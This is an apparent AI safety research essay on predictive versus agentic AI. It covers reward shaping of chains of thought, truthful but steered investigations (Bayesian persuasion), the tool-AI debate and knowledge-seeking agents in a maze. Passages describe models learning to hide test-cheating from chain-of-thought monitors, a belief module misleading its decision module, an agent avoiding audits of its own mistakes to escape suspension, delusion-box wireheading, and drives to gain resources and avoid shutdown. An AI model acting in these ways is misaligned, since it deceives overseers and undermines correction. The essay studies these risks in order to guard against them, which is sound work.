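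Christiano connects this with the argument about priors in *Better priors as a safety problem*. Fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, so the network needs more data and generalizes in ways people wouldn't endorse. He thinks this is a safety problem as well as an inefficiency. Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they argue that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

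There is now good evidence that networks can learn to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) found internal representations of future moves in a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without a built-in planner. Altering those representations changed the network's play. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhymes before it began the next line of a poem. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit".

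Neither result shows a predictor that has goals for the world. The Sokoban network was rewarded for winning, and choosing a rhyme in advance helps a model continue a poem. Studies of deployed language models can't isolate the effect of training on prediction, because these models are also trained on ratings and tasks. There is no publicly known case of a network trained only on prediction that distorted its forecasts for an aim of its own. A useful experiment would train networks on fixed records and test whether their forecasts change when the question implies that people will act on the answer. A negative result wouldn't rule out the effect in larger networks.

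### Whether discovery needs a planner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that discovery itself is the problem. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines training a language model on data without any linear algebra, then giving it linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the textbooks. Each sentence in them relates one unfamiliar concept to another, so the model can't understand eigenvectors before it understands matrix multiplication. The model passes the text through a fixed number of layers for every word it writes, which limits how many concepts it can build on one another. Byrnes says the model's notes don't help, because it must read them with the same unchanged weights.

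A student with the same books would struggle for weeks, but her brain would change as she worked, until the sentences began to make sense. Byrnes thinks real invention needs this kind of continuing change. Something has to guide the change, and in his account the brain does this by reinforcing productive lines of thought. If so, a system that invents concepts would have to choose its thoughts by their results. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he expects superhuman AI to be ruthless unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. He attributes the danger to consequentialism, the selection of actions or thoughts by their results, which he thinks gives most reinforcement learning and planning their power.

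Several commenters disagreed about the language model. One pointed out that it can write an explanation and feed it back to its early layers, which gets around the limit on any single pass. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it can easily use. Another cited February 2026 work by the company Sakana AI that trains a second network to turn documents into weight changes almost instantly, but Byrnes did not count this as real continual learning. Nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment, and Byrnes's supporting observations about what language models can't invent may not hold for newer models.

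A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked whether an AI could learn by imitation whatever process people use to invent things, without becoming a ruthless consequentialist. The simplest alternative to reinforcement is to sample many ideas from a fixed generator and check them. How well this works depends on when they are checked. Suppose an explanation needs five unusual steps, and the generator proposes each one with probability 1/100. The search takes 10 billion attempts on average if a checker can test only the finished explanation, but 500 if it can test every step.

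Judging each step chooses thoughts for their usefulness, as Byrnes says discovery must, but it need not train a planner. If the generator stays fixed, only the explanation remains when the search ends. Reinforcement changes the generator, so the habits that led to success carry over to the next problem. These may include good habits, such as looking for shared plumbing, and bad ones, such as influencing whoever does the scoring. The drawback of a fixed generator is that the hundredth problem of this kind takes as many attempts as the first. For a truly new concept, each step may have a probability far below 1/100, and the checker may not understand the concept well enough to recognize progress.

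*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, locates the difficulty in abduction, which it describes as a creative leap that invents a cause for a surprising event. For the infections on ward 4, abduction is the step of proposing the drainpipe as the cause. We can deduce that the drainpipe should contain the bacterium if that explanation is true, and find by induction that wards with shared pipes have more outbreaks. Both of these results can be checked. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, the researcher Tom Zahavy points out that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves solutions step by step, needs a clear error signal, and that Einstein had none. As a remedy, Zahavy suggests a world model in which an AI can act and see what happens. That would help a system carry out thought experiments, but the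 system would also have to choose imagined actions by what they reveal, which brings it closer to the planner Byrnes describes.

### When beliefs earn the agent's reward

Reinforcing thoughts is especially risky when the reward measures the whole agent's success. *Embedded Agency*, a series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant about agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses this problem for an agent with separate subsystems for beliefs and actions. If the belief subsystem is rewarded for the whole agent's success, it has an incentive to mislead the action subsystem.

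Suppose a ward has a 20% risk of an outbreak, which would cost 20 units. A hygiene drive costs 1 unit and halves the risk. D is mild and orders a drive only if M reports a risk of at least 30%. If M reports 20%, D does nothing and the expected cost is 0.2 × 20 = 4. If M reports 30%, D orders the drive and the expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. An M that is rewarded for low costs will therefore learn to report 30%. If D's threshold rises to 40%, M will learn to report 40%. M is then effectively choosing the actions, so D's mildness no longer restrains them. Scoring M's reports on similar past wards with a Brier score would instead add 0.01 to its expected penalty for reporting 30%.

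Reasoning models, language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer, have no separate M to score. In a common training method, the model attempts a problem several times, and attempts with above-average rewards are made more likely. If two of four attempts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.5, so each successful attempt gets a boost of 0.5 across its whole chain of thought. A successful chain may contain the false claim that a patient was infected on arrival and a second mistake that cancels it out. Training then reinforces both mistakes along with the correct answer.

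How much this matters depends on the target. When a model writes a formal proof, a program can check every step, so the chain of thought can't earn the reward by persuading anyone. The chain may still contain false beliefs, but only ones that don't invalidate the proof. When the target is a human rating, the model can earn reward by misleading the rater. If raters approve a correct but cautious explanation of an outbreak 60% of the time, and a wrong but confident one 70% of the time, training will favour the wrong one. The model may learn to argue for conclusions that raters like, a tendency that researchers have begun to measure.

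Automatic tests of code fall between a proof and a rating, because a program can pass them without doing what its users want. Baker and colleagues (2025) found, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that an OpenAI model sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it would cheat on coding tests, and then did so. When they strongly penalized such thoughts during training, the model learned to cheat without stating its intention. A builder who wants to use the chain of thought as evidence about M's beliefs should therefore be very careful about rewarding or penalizing it.

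Byrnes, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, discusses reinforcement with verifiable rewards as a "thin layer" of consequentialism in today's models. His interviewer was surprised that the latest version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was so capable yet still friendly and open to correction. This is some evidence that reinforcement need not overwhelm what a model learned by imitation, although we can't be sure of a model's aims from its friendly behaviour.

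### Keeping the generator away from the verdict

If a strong generator is necessary, a builder can at least keep it from setting M's probabilities. A proposer generates explanations, and an independent checker tests them on data the proposer hasn't seen. The Scientist AI Explainer works similarly, with the predictor evaluating its statements. The builder must reward the checker separately, for accuracy and not for approving explanations that later prove useful to the hospital. The builder can then train the proposer with reinforcement learning, and even let it plan, with less risk of distorting M's probabilities.

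A strong search still needs a checker with a very low error rate. If the proposer submits 10,000 false explanations and the checker wrongly passes 1% of them, 100 will get through. An error rate of one in a million would reduce that to 0.01 on average, but six infected patients may not provide enough evidence for such a strict test. The hospital would then reject the drainpipe explanation along with the false ones, at least until it had samples from the pipes. As in Zahavy's point about Einstein, a checker can miss a good idea whose confirming evidence doesn't exist yet.

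A proposer with its own aims could also choose among the explanations that pass. If 1,000 would pass and it submits only one, it has about 10 bits of influence over what M receives. Submitting the whole list reduces this influence but gives the checker more to check.

Posterior sampling offers another protection. It picks explanations at random in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose 1,000 honest explanations each have a weight of 1, and one bad explanation has a weight of 100 because of a flaw in the scoring. A maximizing search, which takes the explanation with the highest score, always picks the bad one, while sampling picks it 100 times in 1,100, or about 9% of the time. But sampling picks any particular honest explanation, including the true one, only about once in 1,100 draws. It is also hard to do accurately, and it would hardly help against the malign program with 1,000 times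 the honest one's weight.

A builder could also limit what a hypothesis may represent. A limit on running time excludes simulated universes, but it also excludes accurate theories that are slow to compute, and it may push the search towards the fast inner learners described above. Banning agents from hypotheses would be worse for the hospital, because M could no longer represent the manager who hides outbreaks. A narrower rule would allow agents in the world that M describes but not in the procedure that computes its forecasts. A programmer can enforce that rule in ordinary code by inspecting the procedure, but in a neural network the description and the procedure share weights. Training that rewards a network for passing a test for inner planners may produce a planner that the test doesn't detect.

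## Choosing which questions to ask

Before a checker can test the drainpipe explanation, someone has to decide to sample the pipes. The laboratory could swab nurses' hands or compare the patients' drug charts instead, and it can't do everything at once. Because M's probabilities depend on the evidence it receives, whoever chooses the questions has some influence over what M believes and what D does, even if every answer is true.

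### How a truthful investigation can favour one verdict

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show how far this influence can go. Their example is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. The judge wants correct verdicts and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full results.

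With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an imperfect investigation whose results have these probabilities:

| Defendant | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 1 | 0 |
| Innocent | 3/7 | 4/7 |

Out of 100 defendants, the result points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees this result knows that the chance of guilt is 50%, so she convicts, and the prosecutor gets 60 convictions. She knows how he designed the investigation, but she can't do better by ignoring it. She also gains nothing from it, because her verdicts are correct in 70 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everyone.

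Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's possible beliefs average out to her initial one, and here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she needs a probability t to convict, the prosecutor can convict at most 0.3/t of defendants. At a threshold of 90% that is 33%, barely more than the 30% he would convict with a perfect investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he can't do better by communicating in some other way, so at a threshold of 50%, he can convict at most 60% of defendants if the judge understands the investigation. A judge who took every result at face value would be easier to exploit, because the prosecutor could order a test that incriminates everyone.

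Suppose ward 4 has a 30% chance of a hidden outbreak, and D closes the ward if M's probability reaches 50%. An empty ward records no infections, so an agent that aims for a low count has a reason to get ward 4 closed. It could order a swab test that always detects the outbreak strain but also reacts to a harmless relative in 3/7 of wards without an outbreak. M would interpret every result correctly, and D would close the ward 60% of the time.

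Scoring M's forecasts would not expose this. Half of the wards that M gives a 50% chance of an outbreak would have one, so M would be perfectly calibrated. The test would even reduce M's expected Brier loss from 0.21 to 0.15. The problem appears only when someone compares the chosen test with the alternatives, since a perfect test would have reduced the loss to zero.

A more accurate M also makes this kind of steering easier. If the true rate of guilt were 25%, the prosecutor's incriminating result would raise the probability of guilt to only about 44%, and the judge would never convict. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the initial probability, a problem that an agent with an excellent world model would rarely have.

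Announcing the investigation in advance is only a partial remedy. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients, which makes it harder to change the design after seeing results. But the prosecutor hides nothing, so he could register his investigation and still get his 60 convictions. He relies on the judge's threshold. If D instead ordered one hour of extra cleaning for each percentage point of risk, it would order 30 hours on average whatever tests the agent chose, but this kind of proportional response isn't possible for all-or-nothing decisions such as closing a ward.

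### When the questioner has no stake

The prosecutor's result depends on his preferring one verdict. An agent with no preference about whether the ward closes has no reason to favor a test for falsely incriminating 3/7 of healthy wards, but it might choose that test because it is cheap. The ward would still close 60% of the time. A lopsided investigation is therefore a reason to check whether the agent has a goal, but it does not prove that it has one.

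One way to tell the difference is to offer the agent a perfect test for free. An agent that only wanted to save money should accept it. The prosecutor would refuse, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that after his best investigation he never wants to learn more, whatever the result. The judge's beliefs are also a clue. She is certain of innocence whenever she acquits, but when she convicts she has just enough evidence to do so and is only 50% sure of guilt. An investigator who wanted correct verdicts would look further into those 50% cases, where another result could easily change the decision.

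Wanting to be accurate can also distort the choice of questions. If an agent chooses its own questions and the builder scores its average accuracy, it will do best by asking easy ones. An honest forecast of an event with a 1% chance has an expected Brier loss of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an event with an even chance. The agent could therefore improve its score without learning anything, by forecasting near-certain events such as sunrises. To avoid this, a builder can score M only on questions that M did not choose.

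A predictor with no stake in the outcome can still be part of a system that pursues a goal. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio explained how to turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking it "agentic questions", such as how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. A program could similarly ask how likely each available test's result is to make D close the ward, then order the test with the highest probability. The program would reproduce the prosecutor's strategy using only honest answers. Consequence-invariant training of the predictor would not prevent this, because the goal is in the program that asks the questions.

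### The debate over tool AI

One response is to leave the choices to people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which criticised an organisation that hoped to give a superintelligent agent a safe goal. He put the chance that such an attempt would end badly at over 90%, even if 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the design. He preferred tools like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. In his account, a tool may calculate the best action in the same way as an agent, but it explains that action instead of carrying it out.

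Some people objected that a tool needs data, and that collecting data is already an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool would take its existing data as fixed. If more data would help, it would tell the user what to collect and why. Programmers could also permit a few safe actions, such as search-engine queries, and stop reviewing a kind of request once they had learned from experience that the review was unnecessary.

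Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a tool makes important choices before it displays anything. Even a route planner doesn't check every route, and on harder problems the answer depends partly on which solutions the search can easily generate. Researchers needed about 30 years and had to devise new algorithms to show that any Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves and that some positions need all 20. A tool that could outdo those researchers would have to do original research and write its own code.

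The agent must also choose how to explain the result. The chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations of the game, so any explanation a person can read leaves out nearly all of it. Yudkowsky points out that a program that chooses explanations by predicting their effect on the user's beliefs is optimizing those beliefs. If it chooses explanations by how good the outcome will be, it may prefer a false one that leads the user to a good result.

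Karnofsky's answer on data collection faces a similar difficulty. A tool that shows the hospital 10 of 1,000 possible tests has made most of the choice before anyone reviews it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that when a tool looks for the best plan using everything its controller owns, the tool itself may be the most powerful of those resources, so it might advise the hospital to let it run the laboratory. Still, the hospital can read and reject that advice, whereas an agent might take control. Karnofsky's proposal keeps this advantage as long as people actually review the requests.

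Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that people would not keep using AIs only as tools whose answers humans review before acting. If human review takes half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process, so competitors will be tempted to drop the review. The essay also argues that agents will be better at prediction, because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to think about each problem. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience to learn when this is best, it should perform at least as well as a tool.

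Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a disinfectant works above some unknown concentration between 0% and 100%, and the hospital wants to locate that point to within 0.1 percentage points. Testing evenly spaced concentrations chosen in advance would require about 1,000 samples, but 10 are enough if each test splits the remaining range in half. Gwern also notes that records of expert behaviour contain few examples of the worst mistakes, since experts avoid them. A predictor trained on such records may be very unreliable in those situations. Gwern concedes that systems with more choices are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

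The economic prediction has held up well. Bengio, who would rather have started with predictors, acknowledged to Wiblin that people want agents and are building them. The claim about prediction is harder to judge. The research agents of 2025 and 2026 have more freedom to choose their data, but they also have tools, long running times and extra training, so we can't tell from their successes how much that freedom helped. A better test would give two copies of a model the same computing budget and let only one choose what to learn from.

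A small, older experiment gives the claim some support. Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (*Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, 2016) trained neural networks to identify images by requesting a few pixels at a time. The networks classified images better than earlier systems while looking at less of each image. Bachman and his colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favoured their networks, because the designers of the earlier systems had not tried to limit the information their systems used.

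But some of the benefits Gwern describes don't require an agent with aims in the world. A few lines of code can run the halving search for the disinfectant, choosing each test based on the last result, without any preference about which concentration works. The same is true of many of Gwern's examples from neural networks, such as attention mechanisms, which set how much each part of an input affects the computation. Gwern makes a strong case for letting M adapt its questions to what it has learned, but a much weaker case for rewarding M for what people do with the answers.

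### Rules for inquiry and rules for belief

If M may adapt its questions, the builder has to decide whether choosing them well is part of having accurate beliefs. Philosophers have a related dispute about the norms of inquiry, which they call "zetetic" norms. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, imagines standing outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. She could learn a great deal by watching the crowd around her, but then she would lose count.

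Friedman thinks two plausible norms conflict here. One permits people to believe anything for which they have excellent evidence. The other requires anyone who wants to answer a question to do what is necessary to answer it, which here includes ignoring the crowd. So the norms both permit and forbid her to learn about the passers-by. Since she regards both as epistemic, she concludes that the usual account of epistemic norms is incoherent.

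Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, accepts the tension but denies that it is an inconsistency. One norm applies to a belief and the other to the process that led to it, and the two evaluations can differ. He compares this with a lifeguard who sees a dozen swimmers in trouble and immediately goes to the nearest. She could have seen that another swimmer needed help more urgently, so she formed the wrong intention. But choosing quickly was still the right procedure, because a more careful comparison would have taken too much time.

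Other replies also try to avoid rewriting the norms of belief. Falbo argues in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* (2023) that norms of inquiry are practical and not distinctively epistemic. Haziza offers another way to keep both sets of norms in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*. *An instrumentalist unification of zetetic and epistemic reasons* (2021) looks for a single account of both.

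The disagreement affects how much freedom an AI designer gives the agent. If asking good questions is part of believing well, then a proposal that sets no limit on epistemic optimization seems to set no limit on inquiry either. Friedman's argument needs only a norm of taking the necessary means to an answer, but she says she is inclined towards a norm that demands the best means. Someone counting windows can follow that stronger norm harmlessly, but a powerful hospital agent might take blood from every patient every day. Thorstad's distinction suits the proposal better, since M can base its probabilities on the evidence while D decides, mildly, how much evidence to seek.

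One of Thorstad's examples shows how an interest in knowledge can itself distort an inquiry. The head of a laboratory is rude to her employees, who give her plenty of evidence that they dislike her. She ignores it because believing they dislike her would make her less productive and leave many research questions unanswered. A hospital agent could have a similar reason not to investigate its own mistakes. If the hospital discovered them, it might suspend the agent, and the agent would then answer fewer questions. An audit should therefore check whether the agent avoids questions about its own reliability.

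Some gaps are inevitable, however. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Thorstad's later book defends avoiding mental clutter as a legitimate reason not to pursue more evidence. An AI should record any such omission. M should report "no sign of resistance" only if someone looked for resistance, and should otherwise report that nobody looked.

### Four ways to set the agenda

A builder can let people choose the questions, draw them from a fixed distribution, pick those most valuable for the task, or follow the agent's curiosity. The table compares the drawbacks of these options and the most likely ways they could introduce a goal.

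| Method | Main cost | How a goal could enter | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose | Staff time, and questions that nobody thinks of | Staff avoid awkward topics, or the AI steers them through its suggestions | Staff approve almost every suggestion, while some topics never come up |
| Fixed distribution | Many tests that teach little | The author of the list leaves something out | Problems keep appearing in areas the list doesn't cover |
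| Value for the task | No effort to learn about harms outside the task | The task's utilities determine what is worth knowing | The agent never asks about side effects |
| General curiosity | Effort spent on useless facts | Gaining information becomes a goal of its own | The agent pursues surprising facts with no use and asks for ever more access |

Letting people choose the questions doesn't guarantee a neutral choice. The Mongolian hospitals that feared punishment for reporting infections had a reason not to look for them. Staff may also stop examining an AI's suggestions carefully once they trust it, as Gwern warns. A hospital could occasionally insert a pointless test among the suggestions to see whether anyone rejects it.

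A fixed distribution is inefficient, but the agent can't steer it once someone has written it, so it is a good check on the other methods. Suppose an agent avoids topics that make up 5% of a catalogue of questions. If the hospital also asks 100 questions drawn at random from the catalogue, the probability that all of them miss those topics is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Reviewers can then see whether the answers would have changed any of D's decisions. If the answers would have changed decisions repeatedly, and always in the same direction, the gaps are unlikely to be accidental.

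The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of deciding now, minus any utility lost by asking. The perfect outbreak test in the earlier example was worth 0.20 before subtracting that loss. By Good's theorem, the value is never negative for an agent that maximizes expected utility, provided asking loses no utility. Choosing questions by this value directs effort to answers that could change a decision, which is usually what a hospital wants.

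Its weakness is that it leaves out whatever the task leaves out. Suppose protocol A would prevent three infections a month and protocol B would prevent two, but A has a 50% chance of breeding resistant bacteria. If the utilities count only infections, the agent will choose A whether or not it breeds resistance, so finding out has no value. If resistance counts as a loss of four infections, A is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, and the agent chooses B, which is worth 2. If the agent could first find out whether A breeds resistance, it would choose A when A is safe and B otherwise, for an average of 2.5, so the question is now worth 0.5. A builder can reduce this problem by calculating the value of each question for several goals, including those of people outside the task.

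Choosing questions by their value for the task causes another problem for mild agents. The satisficer described earlier did worse after learning whether state S held, so under this rule it would refuse a free test, as the prosecutor would, even though it isn't trying to mislead anyone. The earlier remedy, choosing an act before looking at the result, also removes its reason to refuse the test.

Curiosity can help an agent notice things that the task's utilities would never lead it to ask about. Bachman and colleagues rewarded their networks both for doing the task and for each request that improved the networks' prediction of the whole image. They found that the second reward improved performance on the task. Their setting was unusually safe, because looking at part of an image doesn't change the image.

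Their design would need changes for use in a hospital, though. The same layers of each network produced both its beliefs and its choice of questions, so rewards for asking useful questions also shaped the beliefs. This did little harm when the task was to predict correctly. But if the reward came from a low infection count, the same arrangement would train M on what the hospital wants. The part that chooses questions should therefore have its own weights, and its reward should never update M. Without the task reward, the remaining reward would favour the drainpipe over any other puzzle in the building only if the drainpipe offered more to learn.

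## What an agent that only seeks knowledge would do

Suppose the hospital drops the task and rewards an agent only for what it learns. If such an agent were harmless however hard it pursued information, a builder could safely let it choose all its own questions. Theorists have precisely defined agents of this kind, proved what they would eventually learn, and run small versions in simulated mazes.

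### Two ways to reward learning

Much of this work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI weighs explanations of its data much as Solomonoff's predictor does, then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau proposed an agent halfway between Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. It acts, as AIXI does, but its only goal is to explore its world completely, so it doesn't need a teacher to supply rewards. An agent that seeks rewards has to divide its time between using what it knows and finding out more. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau pointed out that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this tradeoff, because it only wants to find out more.

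There are two main versions. Both give each candidate environment ν a weight w(ν), which is the probability that ν is the true one. The agent's forecast for its next observation, e, averages the forecasts of all the candidates:

ξ(e) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(e).

Orseau's 2011 agent gets utility −log ξ(e) from observing e, so less likely observations give it more utility. Its expected utility is −Σ_e ξ(e) log ξ(e), the entropy of the observation, which measures in bits how unpredictable the observation is.

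Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, studied an agent that earns the fall in the entropy of its weights instead. An observation that leaves those weights unchanged earns nothing, however surprising it was. The expected information gain is

Σ_ν w(ν) Σ_e ν(e) log(ν(e)/ξ(e)).

The inner sum, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one candidate's forecast is from the average forecast. The gain is therefore large when candidates that the agent considers plausible have very different forecasts.

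The entropy of an observation equals its expected information gain plus the average noise, which is the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew the true environment. The coins in the table illustrate the difference. For the coin of unknown bias, the agent initially treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

| Next flip | Entropy (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
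| A coin known to be fair | 1 | 0 |
| A coin of unknown bias, first flip | 1 | 0.28 |
| The same coin after 50 heads and 50 tails | 1 | 0.007 |
| A coin with either two heads or two tails, first flip | 1 | 1 |
| The same coin, second flip | 0 | 0 |

The entropy-seeker has no preference among the first four flips. It could keep flipping the fair coin forever without learning anything. The information-seeker ignores the fair coin, flips the unknown coin until the gain is no longer worth the time, and flips the last coin once. Orseau acknowledged to Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent might stare forever at a television showing static. In a hospital, it might watch a faulty monitor that displays random numbers instead of examining the drains that are spreading an infection.

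The two agents agree only when there is no noise, as with the last coin. Without noise, an observation can be unpredictable only because the agent doesn't yet know which world it is in.

An information-seeker does not avoid evidence that might make it less certain, because the gain from a test, averaged over all its possible results, is never negative. A single result can still be a loss. For example, if the agent is 99% sure that a bacterium is not resistant and a test lowers that to 50%, the entropy of its belief rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

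### What the theorems promise

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) summarizes the main guarantee, which is that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in any deterministic computable environment. This means that the value of what they do converges to the best achievable value by their own standard. The information-seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. AIXI generally doesn't, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. The information-seeker's predictions would be very useful to the hospital, whose decision rule requires knowing what each rejected protocol would have done.

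Noise is the case that the 2013 agent was designed for. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, states its optimality for environments in general, whereas Leike and Hutter attribute the result only to deterministic ones. Either way, the guarantees have several conditions:

- The true environment must be among the candidates. No amount of curiosity will lead an agent to the drainpipe if none of its hypotheses includes plumbing.
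- Orseau's proof covers only certain horizon functions, which determine how much the agent cares about each future step.
- The ideal agent is not something anyone can run. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker with a finite lifetime by revising its answer again and again, but nobody can tell when the answer has become good enough.
- Some questions have no answer in the data. Aslanides gives the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before Tuesday can rule out.

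Optimality is also a weaker property than it sounds. Aslanides points out that an agent stuck in an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, because no other behaviour would do better there. Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would have nothing left to learn. This preserves the agent's ability to learn but doesn't protect the patients, since their deaths would not stop it from learning.

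### Curiosity in a small maze

Aslanides implemented these agents in JavaScript, with approximate planning, and compared them in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. At each step, an agent simulated 600 possible futures, up to six moves ahead, then moved to a neighbouring tile or stayed put. An agent's score was the percentage of reachable tiles it had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs.

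In one test, Aslanides put a tile that produced random observations next to the starting point. The entropy-seekers stopped and watched it, while the information-seeker ignored it and explored the maze.

The other tests had no such tile, but the dispenser was also a source of noise. Aslanides gave the agents two models of the maze. In the first, an agent knew the layout and that there was exactly one dispenser, so it only had to learn the dispenser's location. In the second, it had separate beliefs about each tile. He also included a second entropy-seeker, the "Square" agent, whose reward is −ξ(e) instead of −log ξ(e). The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

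| Agent | One unknown location | Separate beliefs about each tile |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeker | 77.2 (20.6) | 98.8 (0.9) |
| Entropy-seeker, Square | 66.2 (27.4) | 86.9 (7.8) |
| Entropy-seeker, logarithmic | 65.9 (29.6) | 72.7 (10.0) |

The information-seeker did best with both models, though its lead in the first column is only a little over twice the standard error. Part of that lead was accidental. Once the information-seeker had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every action was worth zero and it moved at random, which took it onto new tiles. The entropy-seekers stayed on the dispenser, the only unpredictable thing left in the maze.

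That random walk shows that a purely knowledge-seeking agent won't necessarily stop when it has nothing left to learn. It becomes indifferent among all its actions, which in a hospital might include switching off a ventilator. Its builder therefore has to specify what it should do at that point.

The entropy-seekers collected more reward than a reward-seeking agent with the same prior and planner. They had some advantage because the noisy tile was also the rewarding one, but Aslanides had no good explanation for the size of the gap. He could not rule out a bug in the planner, though he considered one unlikely because the agents differed by a single line of code. The experiments illustrate the theory well, but they are too small and simple to show how a capable system would behave outside a maze.

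The single line of code also matters for safety, because replacing reward with information does not change the planner, which still searches for the action with the highest value. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) likewise notes that knowledge-seeking agents differ from the reward-seeking one only in their utility functions.

### An agent that can falsify its own evidence

Seeking knowledge has one clear advantage over most other goals. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent change what it observes. They asked which of four ideal agents would use it.

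The first agent seeks reward, which arrives as part of its observations. It can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that, if the agent's average reward without the box would be r, it will use the box by the time its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r). When r is 0.5, that threshold is 67%.

The second agent has a goal defined by what it observes, such as a laboratory report with no infections. It will use the box to display such a report if that takes fewer steps than producing a real one. The third agent earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It will have the box produce a predictable sequence, such as endless zeros, and predict each one.

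The fourth agent is the knowledge-seeker, in roughly its 2011 form. It gains by ruling out possible worlds, and it can't rule out any by reading back what it wrote. Constant use of the box would also hide the real environment, where it still has something to learn. Ring and Orseau conclude that it would not use the box consistently. They argue for this but don't prove it, and their argument is about an ideal agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

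The third agent matters most for the proposal because it is rewarded for accuracy, as M is, and ends up blind. Orseau described a related failure to Muehlhauser, in which an agent whose only goal was to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap where every observation is the same. M avoids this as long as it has no control over its inputs and the builder scores it on records M can't alter.

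The result also has limits. The 2011 agent's preference for noise is itself a kind of self-deception, as Orseau conceded. Real agents also don't know the results of calculations they haven't done, so one could have the box display the next million digits of some hard computation and learn something from every digit without learning anything about the hospital.

Orseau suspected that knowledge might be the only interesting goal an agent can't fake, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* offers another protection besides curiosity. It proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the environment instead of from its raw observations. An agent that wants fewer infections in the world as its model represents it gains nothing from a false report, because the model also represents the report as false. This depends on the model being accurate, and the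 paper gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The proposal fits this approach well, since D already works from M's account of the ward.

### From curiosity to laboratories

A knowledge-seeker that doesn't deceive itself is more effective in the real world, which has both benefits and drawbacks. Extra instruments would let it run more experiments, extra energy would let it run them for longer, and more computing power would help it interpret the results. In Aslanides's implementation, the worst-case amount of computation the information-seeker needs for planning grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, so ten times as many hypotheses could require a hundred times as much. Being switched off would end its learning.

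An extra instrument can't reduce the most an ideal maximizer can expect to learn, since the maximizer can leave it unused. If the instrument might help answer a question that is still open, the maximizer is better off having it.

Steve Omohundro's list of instrumental goals, which includes acquiring resources and avoiding destruction, applies to an agent that only seeks knowledge. Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* argues that such goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so it covers this agent too. Both arguments are informal, and neither is specific to curiosity.

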